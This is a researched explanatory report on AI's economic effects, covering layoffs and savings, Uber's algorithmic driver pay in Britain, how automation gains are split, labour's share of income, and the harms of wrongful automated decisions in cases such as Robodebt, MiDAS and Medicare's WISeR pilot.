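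Companies may also dismiss staff to fund that spending, even if AI can't do their work. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would help it "self-fund further investment in AI". Angelo (2026) reports in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* that Microsoft and Meta have also said they needed to cut staff to free up cash. AI can fairly be said to have caused such layoffs, but they don't show how much labour it can replace.

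Customer service offers more convincing examples of replacement. The business software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that boards are increasingly ordering managers to automate this kind of work. A company can soon find out if it has automated too much of it.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, offered the workers their jobs back and admitted that the roles had not been redundant.

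Such reversals may be fairly common. HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* cites an Orgvue survey in which 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in the hope of AI savings later had to rehire. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits when employers worry about cutting the wrong jobs. About two thirds of the organisations that cut jobs had apparently not rehired, and some of their cuts may have worked as planned.

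### What firms have saved

The finance chiefs at large firms reported that AI reduced employment by 0.01% and labour costs per worker by 0.03% in 2025. For 2026 they expected reductions of 0.7% and 0.28%, which together would take roughly 1% off the wage bill.

If the average employee costs $80,000 a year, that would save about $800 per employee. The median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, so the wage savings alone could cover the cost. This forecast is rough because it compares an average with a median, and because the executives chose from broad ranges such as "1 to 5%". Tom's Hardware reports that 53% of the chief executives in Oliver Wyman's 2026 survey said it was too early to judge the return on their AI investments, up from 41% a year earlier.

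Job cuts don't seem to distinguish firms that profit from AI from those that don't. Angelo describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported reducing their workforce, and cuts were about as common at companies with low returns as at those with high returns. The cuts may still have saved money. A company could save on wages but lose as much through worse service, or it may be too soon to see the benefit.

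Baslandze and colleagues found a similar pattern. Firms that used AI largely to develop or improve products expected revenue per worker to grow by about 1.2 percentage points more in 2026 than other firms did. For firms that put a high priority on reducing labour costs, the difference was 0.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Layoffs may also make the remaining staff less willing to use AI. Ma found that employees' online comments about AI became much more negative after their company announced AI-related cuts. Companies whose staff felt better about AI also tended to be more productive, but that may be because productive companies have happier employees.

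Executives also perceive larger gains than their accounts show. Finance chiefs thought AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by an average of 2.1% at large firms and 1.7% at small ones. But their figures for revenue and employment implied an average gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues suspect that the revenue will come later, as it did with earlier technologies. Some of the perceived gain may also be work that produces nothing customers want.

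Software is a useful test because researchers can count both the code and the finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

The task model would predict a gap like this when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 14 hours of coding and 26 hours of planning, testing and talking to customers. If programmers code 2.8 times as fast with AI, the coding takes 5 hours and the release takes 31 hours instead of 40. The team can then put out only about 29% more releases in the same time.

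A manager who looks only at the amount of code written could badly overestimate how many programmers AI can replace. If AI lets each programmer write 2.8 times as much code but put out only 1.3 times as many releases, a firm that dismissed 64% of its programmers would write about as much code as before but put out less than half as many releases.

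## Who gains and who loses from AI pricing and automation?

Uber's drivers in Britain have earned less per hour since software began setting their pay trip by trip, while Uber has kept more from each hour they drive. Few other cases are so well documented. Nobody has yet measured how the gains from AI are split among customers, workers, managers and shareholders across the whole economy. American workers' share of output is at a record low, but most of the decline came before today's AI, and pay can rise while that share falls.

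### Uber's drivers in Britain

Until 2023, Uber fares in Britain depended on the trip's distance and duration. Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when passengers paid more. In February 2023 Uber began switching to software that sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The software uses the time, the route, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber calls this dynamic pricing, though it also changes how the company and the driver divide the fare. Castillo's finding that surge pricing benefits riders is based on an older system, so it doesn't show who gains from the new one.

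Drivers can't see what a passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this by using data protection law, which lets people in Britain demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, who pick up individual jobs through an app, they collected records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

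After adjusting for inflation, drivers earned an average of £22.20 an hour in the year before the change and £19.06 in the year after. These figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs, and are based on all the time drivers were logged in and available. Uber counts only the time drivers spend carrying a passenger or on the way to one. On that basis, hourly pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

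The economist Jack Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, breaks a driver's hourly pay into three parts:

hourly pay = fare per hour of driving × driver's share of the fare × share of working time spent driving passengers

Judging by the British figures, drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing, and passengers get a car sooner when more drivers are waiting nearby.

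### The same average, a bigger cut

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reported that Uber's commission had risen from about 25% to 29%. The 29% is a median, and the mean stayed at 25%. Uber took a bigger cut of many trips, sometimes more than half the fare, but on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber can keep more money from the same fares even if its average take rate doesn't change. Suppose a driver does one trip for £10 and another for £40. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, its average take rate is still 25%, but it keeps £17.

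Binns and colleagues found in the drivers' records that Uber kept a larger percentage of expensive fares, and that drivers earned less per minute on trips where its cut was larger. After paying the driver, Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, an increase of 38%. The researchers don't say they adjusted these amounts for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase was probably smaller. Uber also has to cover its other costs from this money.

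*FairFare* (2025) collected trip data from US drivers and found that the platform took an average of 33% of the fare, and more on airport trips and during surges. The drivers had guessed 55%, so their complaints are a poor guide to how much the company takes.

### How far to trust the British figures

Uber called some of the study's claims "totally false" and said it didn't recognise the figures, according to the BBC. It also said its average share had been stable for several years, which could be true even if it now keeps more money. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said British drivers took home over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

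The study's own limits matter more. Its 258 volunteers are a tiny part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers unhappy with Uber may be more likely to ask Worker Info Exchange for help. Comparing pay before and after the new software was introduced also can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes, such as in the number of drivers.

That number could explain much of the extra waiting. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) reviews research showing that when Uber raises fares, drivers work more hours, wait longer between trips and end up earning about the same per hour. Some drivers in the British study also complained about a recruitment drive, which could have lengthened waits under the old system too. Uber's bigger cut of expensive fares is much more clearly linked to the software, because Uber couldn't take a bigger cut under a fixed commission.

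Among the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. This drop of £1.45 is smaller than the £3.14 drop across all drivers in the published figures, although Binns and colleagues describe it as larger. The discrepancy may be because they adjusted only one pair of figures for inflation. It is therefore clearer that hourly earnings fell than by how much.

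*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) used Uber's staggered move to algorithmic pay in the US in 2022 to estimate its effects, and found a different division of the gains. Drivers' pay per trip fell and became more personalised, but they waited less between trips and passengers paid lower fares. If that is right, American passengers received part of what drivers lost, and something other than algorithmic pay probably caused Britain's longer waits.

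### Is individual pay a form of discrimination?

The law professor Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that pay set by such software is unfair even when the software works as intended. Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on things like location, behaviour, supply and demand.

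Companies can personalise pay as well as prices. Suppose one driver accepts any trip that pays at least £8, while another turns down anything under £10. A company that knows this can offer the first driver £8 and the second £10 for the same trip.

Dubal objects that this violates the spirit of equal pay for equal work, and that people can't plan their lives around pay they can't predict. Dubal argues that correcting the software's mistakes wouldn't help. For example, cameras in Amazon's delivery vans wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. White House guidance treated the mistake as the harm, whereas Dubal blames a pay system that makes drivers depend on bonuses and scores. Dubal proposes a ban that workers could not waive.

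In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, Sharp argues that collective bargaining becomes much harder when there is no wage rate to negotiate. One of the 11 workers in the report, a London driver called Khurram, says he now works 12 hours a day instead of 10 to make enough money.

The economist Liya Palagashvili replies in *No, AI is not ripping off Uber drivers*, published in The Hill, that trips that look alike are often different jobs. Taking drunk passengers home at 2 a.m. is less pleasant than the same drive at 2 p.m., and fewer people would do it for the same money. Palagashvili adds that drivers' pay varies because riders' fares vary, and that Dubal interviewed drivers who were organising or protesting and so were already unhappy.

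The point about night shifts is a good defence of pay that follows supply and demand, which Dubal's broad definition also covers, but it doesn't justify offering two drivers different amounts for the same trip at the same moment. The claim that pay varies because fares vary is no longer an adequate defence in Britain, where Uber sets the two separately.

It is unclear whether Uber personalises pay in this sense. The company told Michigan Public (2023) that it did not, and that it ignored drivers' acceptance rates and past trips when calculating fares. A year later, its chief executive told investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences". That could mean choosing who gets a trip without changing what it pays, but Dubal counts this as personalised pay too, because it affects drivers' hourly earnings.

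Kala found that pay per trip fell most for drivers who rarely reject offers, as would be expected if the software had learned that they would accept less. But once offers vary more, drivers who turn down the worst ones will earn more per trip even if everyone gets the same offers. In the British data, the drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers. To find out whether Uber offers less to drivers who rarely reject offers, researchers would need to see what it offers different drivers for the same trip at the same time.

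The practice may be spreading. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026) describes a report by the think tank Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which found that software vendors were selling similar pay systems to other industries.

### Who ends up with a saving

In most industries, a saving from AI goes first to the firm. Suppose AI cuts the cost of delivering a parcel by $1 for each of four identical courier companies. Under RBB Economics' simple pass-through formula, customers would get 80 cents of that saving and the companies would keep 20 cents.

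The company that sells the AI may take some of the dollar before anyone else gets it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) discusses a model by Athey and Scott Morton in which an AI supplier with market power sets its price strategically, which affects how many firms adopt the AI and what displaced workers earn. If the supplier charges the couriers an extra 60 cents a parcel, 40 cents are left, and customers get 32 of those.

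Workers can get a share of the saving if AI makes them more productive or creates new tasks, but only if they can credibly threaten to leave. Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, ε, which is the percentage by which the hours people work for a firm rise when it raises pay by 1%. In the standard model,

pay = value of the work to the firm × ε / (1 + ε)

If ε is 4, people leave readily when pay falls, and the firm pays them four fifths of what their work is worth to it. If ε is 1, it pays them half.

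Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, estimated Uber's power over drivers' pay from experiments in which pay varied at random. The estimates imply that drivers without access to a rival app are paid 68% less than the value of their work, and that drivers with access to one rival are paid about 50% less. Fisher used public data from around 2017 and estimated an elasticity of 4.27, which implies a gap of about a fifth. The size of Uber's power over pay is therefore very uncertain, but access to a rival app clearly helps drivers.

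Underpaying drivers doesn't necessarily make rides cheaper. In Fisher's model, Uber doesn't pass the savings on to passengers, because low pay keeps drivers away and lower fares would attract more passengers, so everyone would wait longer. Passengers and drivers both lose in this model. Kala's finding that fares fell is evidence against it, although that finding concerns a newer pay system.

Paying drivers more doesn't necessarily cost the platform money either. In February 2024 Lyft, Uber's main American rival, guaranteed drivers in some cities at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. Li, Liu and Sundararajan studied about 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles for *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026). Drivers worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours for Lyft and earned more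 per hour. Riders booked more trips, and Lyft's earnings didn't fall. Lyft supplied the data but didn't pay the researchers. Some of the extra hours probably came from people who would otherwise have driven for Uber, so if Uber had done the same, both companies might have gained less.

Gig workers have more power when customers don't see them as interchangeable. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) found that online freelancers keep a significant share of the surplus because they differ from one another and clients find it hard to search through them all. Ride-hailing drivers have less of this power because passengers rarely care who drives them.

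The firm's owners get whatever customers, workers and suppliers don't. Managers often get some of it too, because many firms pay them partly in shares or profit-based bonuses. Most other people get little, since the richest tenth of American households own most shares.

### What earlier automation did to wages

The best-known estimate of how automation affects wages covers the four decades before today's AI. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided American workers into groups and measured how much each group specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Falling relative wages among the groups that specialised most in this work account for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over that period.

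"Wage structure" here means how much groups earn compared with one another. The estimate doesn't mean that automation caused most of the change in everybody's pay or destroyed more than half of the jobs. In a 2021 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that big increases in wage inequality can accompany modest productivity gains, as one would expect from so-so automation.

AI may not affect the same people as earlier machines and software, which took over routine work, because language models can also write, program and advise. The estimate is good evidence that automation can redistribute a lot of income, but we can't use it to predict which groups will lose this time.

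### Pay can rise while labour's share falls

Labour's share is the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Suppose an hour of work produces $100 of output and workers get 60% of it. If AI raises output to $110 an hour and the workers' share falls to 57%, their pay and benefits rise from $60 to $62.70 an hour, while everyone else's income from that hour rises from $40 to $47.30.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives conditions for this outcome. In its model, σ measures how easily firms can substitute AI for labour, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings. More AI reduces labour's share but raises wages if

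1 < σ < 1/α

If α were one third, wages would fall only if σ were above 3. Existing estimates of σ are below 3, but they are based on past technology. AI that can complete whole projects unaided may be a much closer substitute for people.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also estimates that more automation would raise average wages but reduce labour's share of income. It warns that wages could still fall in some sectors, and that wealth would become more unequal because few people own much capital. If AI raises the return on shares more than the return on savings accounts, families that start out equally rich can end up with very different amounts of wealth, because returns compound. Over 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $761,000 at a 7% return, but to about $324,000 at 4%.

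Labour's share in the US fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. An index in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that it was already about 56% in 2017, so roughly two thirds of the decline happened before language models were in commercial use.

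Labour's share of output has fallen faster since early 2025, but AI isn't the only possible reason. Tariffs rose sharply in 2025 and can make labour's share look smaller. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, excludes tariffs and other taxes on production and imports from its measure of output. By that measure, labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and as of early 2026 Haver saw no sign that AI had pushed it down further.

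Higher prices can reduce labour's share too. If a café pays its staff $6 for every $10 meal, labour's share is 60%. If it raises the price to $12 while pay and sales stay the same, the share drops to 50% without any automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research attributing much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and markups rather than productive equipment. A falling labour share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether firms are replacing workers or overcharging customers.

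### Cheaper services and faster beginners

Many customers gain from pricing and matching software. Hall cites an estimate that American riders got $1.60 of consumer surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX, Uber's standard service, or about $6.8 billion across the country in 2015. This measures what riders gain from the whole service, including its drivers and cars, so only part of the gain comes from the software.

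AI can also help the people who use it at work, especially beginners. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, they resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most in both speed and quality, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

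Beginners may not earn more as a result. If they can soon do nearly as well as veterans, an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. It may also need fewer people to answer the same number of calls. Beginners who already have a job can therefore become more productive while others find it harder to get hired. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI seem to have had more trouble getting hired.

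### The same person can gain and lose

Customers, workers and shareholders are often the same people. An Uber driver takes taxis too, and may have a pension fund that owns Uber shares. Suppose AI changes the yearly incomes and bills of three people like this:

| | As a customer | As a worker | As a shareholder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, call-centre agent | +$400 | −$6,000 | $0 | −$5,600 |
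| Tom, nurse | +$400 | $0 | +$200 | +$600 |
| Elena, manager | +$400 | +$3,000 | +$5,000 | +$8,400 |
| **Average** | **+$400** | **−$1,000** | **+$1,733** | **+$1,133** |

Only Priya loses anything at work, but the average worker loses $1,000. The average person gains $1,133, even though Priya is much worse off. National statistics can mislead in the same way. Labour's share of income includes managers' salaries and bonuses, so it wouldn't change if a firm cut Priya's pay by $3,000 and raised Elena's by the same amount.

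Lower prices are also a poor way to compensate someone like Priya, because everyone gets them. Her savings as a customer would have to be 15 times as large to make up for her lost pay, and Tom and Elena would then each save $6,000 too.

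## What happens to people when an automated decision about them is wrong?

When an automated system wrongly refuses someone money, medical care or a job, that person usually has to spot the mistake and prove it. Many never do, so they go without or bear the cost themselves. The two best-documented failures are Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. In both, governments wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people and took a decade or more to settle the last big claims. Both systems followed fixed rules, while the evidence about AI is newer and weaker, and much of it consists of allegations that no court has ruled on.

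### Why wrongful refusals are cheap

Suppose a health insurer wrongly pays a $1,000 claim. It loses $1,000, and an auditor can find the payment later. If it wrongly refuses the claim instead, it keeps the $1,000, its accounts show no loss, and it learns of the mistake only if the patient complains.

Suppose also that an appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle, and that every wrongly refused patient who appeals wins. Then

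expected cost of a wrongful refusal = share of patients who appeal × ($1,000 + $200)

If 10% of patients appeal, a wrongful refusal costs the insurer $120 on average. If 0.2% appeal, it costs $2.40. Refusing a valid claim costs the insurer more than paying it only if more than five in six patients appeal. The insurer also has little financial reason to check its refusals. If it spends $30 on a doctor's time to check one and finds a mistake, it must also pay the $1,000 claim, for a total of $1,030.

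Lawsuits, regulators and customers who leave can make refusals more expensive, but often only years later. In the meantime, the organisation may not see the problem in its data. A bank finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repay, but never whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A manager who has to reduce bad loans can always do it by refusing more people, and the records will show an improvement.

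### Who appeals, and what appeals can show

Americans rarely appeal when a health insurer refuses a claim. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 0.2% of refused claims in 2021. In the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), patients suing the insurer Cigna cite roughly the same figure and allege that Cigna counts on nearly all patients paying the bill or going without the procedure instead of appealing.

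Medicare is the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and appeals are more common in its private version, Medicare Advantage. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023. Insurers reversed 82% of the appealed refusals, compared with about 41% in the marketplace plans.

Such reversal rates can differ greatly from the share of all refusals that were wrong, though critics often quote them as error rates. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals and 80 of the appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 80%, but the error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 900 refusals were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong. People with a strong case and a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. An appeal can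 also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable. To measure the error rate, someone has to re-examine a random sample of all refusals.

The people a wrong decision would hurt most are often the ones who don't appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't respond to the government's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Deshpande and Li (2019) found in *Who Is Screened Out?* that when the US government closed offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients nearby fell by 16%. The effect was largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions. They studied applications, but an appeal involves at least as much paperwork.

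### Where the mistakes come from

An automated decision can be wrong for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose an insurer uses software to decide when to stop paying for patients' nursing home stays.

The model may be inaccurate, predicting that a patient will be ready to leave after 14 days when similar patients usually need 20. A better model would fix that. The software may also have the wrong target. If it predicts when the average similar patient goes home, but the policy covers care for as long as this particular patient needs it, making the predictions more accurate won't help. The input data may also be wrong, for instance if the hospital recorded a broken wrist instead of a broken hip.

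Or the insurer may simply have a bad rule, such as paying for 14 days and no more. The software then works exactly as intended and is wrong about everyone who needs longer. A clerk could apply the same rule, but would get through far fewer cases and might notice that the results looked odd. (Whether software makes fewer mistakes than people overall is a separate question.)

The best-known cases differ in what kind of software made the decisions and in how much anyone has proved:

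| System | How it works | What we know about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | The government had no legal basis for the debts |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | State review found 93% of the cases it checked were wrong |
| nH Predict | Predictive model | Allegations only |
| PxDx | Fixed rule, then a doctor's sign-off | Allegations only |
| WISeR | Contractors can use AI, with a clinician checking refusals | Refusal figures, but no error rate |
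| Workday | AI recommendations | Allegations only |

### Robodebt

Australia's government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The system compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed yearly income, so the system spread it evenly across the fortnights.

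Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. An automated system averages her A$13,000 over the whole year, which makes it look as though she earned A$500 every fortnight and didn't report it while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income, the system calculates that she owes A$3,250, when she owes nothing.

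Professor Whiteford analysed data that the government gave to the official inquiry and found that almost nobody who had earnings while on benefits earned a steady amount, according to ANU Reporter, a university magazine. The agency could have used its own powers to check with employers, but it expected recipients to disprove the debts, which often meant finding payslips from years earlier. In LSJ, an Australian law journal, a lawyer named Townsend says the system shifted the burden of proof from the agency to recipients.

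The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to a judge's findings reported in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. That is an average of nearly A$2,000 for each person who paid. Some of the 433,000 may have been overpaid, but income averaging couldn't show who owed money or how much, so the government had no basis for any of these debts.

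AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that the government wanted the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million. That was a loss of A$565 million before compensation.

Recipients lost money, and the government sent private debt collectors after some of them. The New Daily (2026) reports that people went into extreme debt, went without food or took their own lives as a result. The Royal Commission, the official inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It also recommended a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

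The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then found new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, and the victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who accept a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

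The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That seems to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, which the government had no right to claim.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency was also short of money when it automated its search for fraud. The state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan’s Ford School (2024). In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases.

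MiDAS compared what workers and employers had reported and sent a questionnaire to people whose records didn't match. If they didn't answer within ten days, it automatically recorded them as having committed fraud, according to a federal appeals court's 2019 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. MiDAS also spread some workers' quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. The agency used it to search up to six years of old claims, so some people had to answer questions about benefits they had received in 2007.

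Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that a state review of some of these cases found 93% of them wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains that the 93% applies only to cases that no human had checked. It also reports that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, which implies that reviewers had looked at about 22,000 cases. So at least 37% of all the flagged cases were wrong, but the 93% rate may not hold for all of them.

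Another widely quoted figure, 92%, is the share of appeals in which the fraud finding was not upheld. It comes from a 2016 finding by the state auditor, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This reversal rate happened to be close to the error rate among the cases the state re-examined. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so many missed the deadline to appeal. The small number of appeals was therefore not a sign that MiDAS was accurate.

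The agency added large fines to the money it demanded, and took some people's wages and other assets. Michigan has acknowledged that nobody double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to reverse false findings and refund people. A separate case over the seizures ended in a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. About 40,000 people had faced accusations, but the lawyers identified only about 8,100 who were eligible for a share, according to the AI Incident Database. Those people would get an average of less than $2,500 each, before legal fees.

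People the agency refused benefits got much less attention than those it accused of fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the share of jobless people in the state who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, a lawyer for claimants who later ran the agency, said the low rate "was baked into the system". Michigan had also tightened its eligibility rules, so MiDAS can't have caused the whole drop. But in 2020, honest mistakes by claimants filling in forms led to 78% of the state's improper refusals, the highest share in the country.

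### nH Predict and PxDx

The American insurer UnitedHealth has used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of past patients. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a set amount for each member, so they keep more of it when a stay is shorter.

Families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the predictions to cut off care in breach of patients' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family alleges that the insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days, and that the family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later. UnitedHealth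 says that the tool is only a guide and that doctors make the decisions.

The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%. They base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, the figure is based on far too few refusals to show how often nH Predict is wrong. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a Senate committee report that linked claims software to a surge in refusals of this kind of care among the largest insurers. That is better evidence that the software changed insurers' behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

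The court may never decide how accurate the model is. The surviving claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, and researchers may learn more from these than from the verdict. The case was still at an early stage when the court postponed several deadlines that May, so nobody yet knows how many patients it could cover.

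Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler. It checks each treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment appropriate, and picks out claims that don't match. Cigna says the tool doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payments to doctors. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

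At that speed, a doctor would need about 100 hours to get through all 300,000 refusals, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed refusals in batches without considering each patient individually. If that is true, these were automated decisions even though a doctor approved every one. We can't tell how many were wrong, because Cigna could be right to refuse a claim that doesn't match the list.

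Patients may not know that software was involved. Three of the people suing Cigna lost part of their case because the judge accepted that they lacked standing to claim that the PxDx software had refused them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The rest of the case was still going in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time.

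### WISeR

In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Doctors had rarely needed advance approval to treat patients on traditional Medicare. Under WISeR, doctors in six states need it for more than a dozen kinds of treatment if they want to be sure of payment. Private companies review the requests and can use AI to do so. They profit from refusals because Medicare pays them a share of the spending they avert.

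Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is 20%. The contractor earns about $200 by refusing the treatment and nothing by approving it. Contractors with poor scores for accuracy and speed get less, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF. A contractor with a poor record would still earn at least $180.

As further safeguards, a clinician has to review every refusal and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS pays the contractor nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, and the contractor must pay for the extra reviews. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. These rules make a wrongful refusal unprofitable mainly when the doctor persists.

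The first results show patients got less treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap was widest in the first three months.

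Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." Contractors didn't necessarily refuse all of that care. Shortly before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was ready. Some doctors may have stopped offering the treatments to avoid the paperwork, and some patients were still waiting.

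Two of the contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Medicare chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the contractors made mistakes. The figures from Texas are better evidence of mistakes. About 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If physicians reviewed all of the other 38%, they approved more than half of them. This rate is more useful than a reversal rate from appeals because it doesn't depend on which patients complained. But it covers one state for a short time, and some of the requests may have been missing documents at first.

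The delays are easier to establish than the errors. Contractors should answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and found that the Arizona contractor had sent no letters. The Arizona company said these problems were technical and didn't affect its clinical reviews, but patients can't appeal a decision they haven't received.

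Ohio doctors told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. The office of Senator Cantwell, a critic of the pilot, published a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which patients were waiting two to four times as long as before to complete treatment. If these patients were eventually approved, a study that counted only final refusals would miss the weeks they spent in pain.

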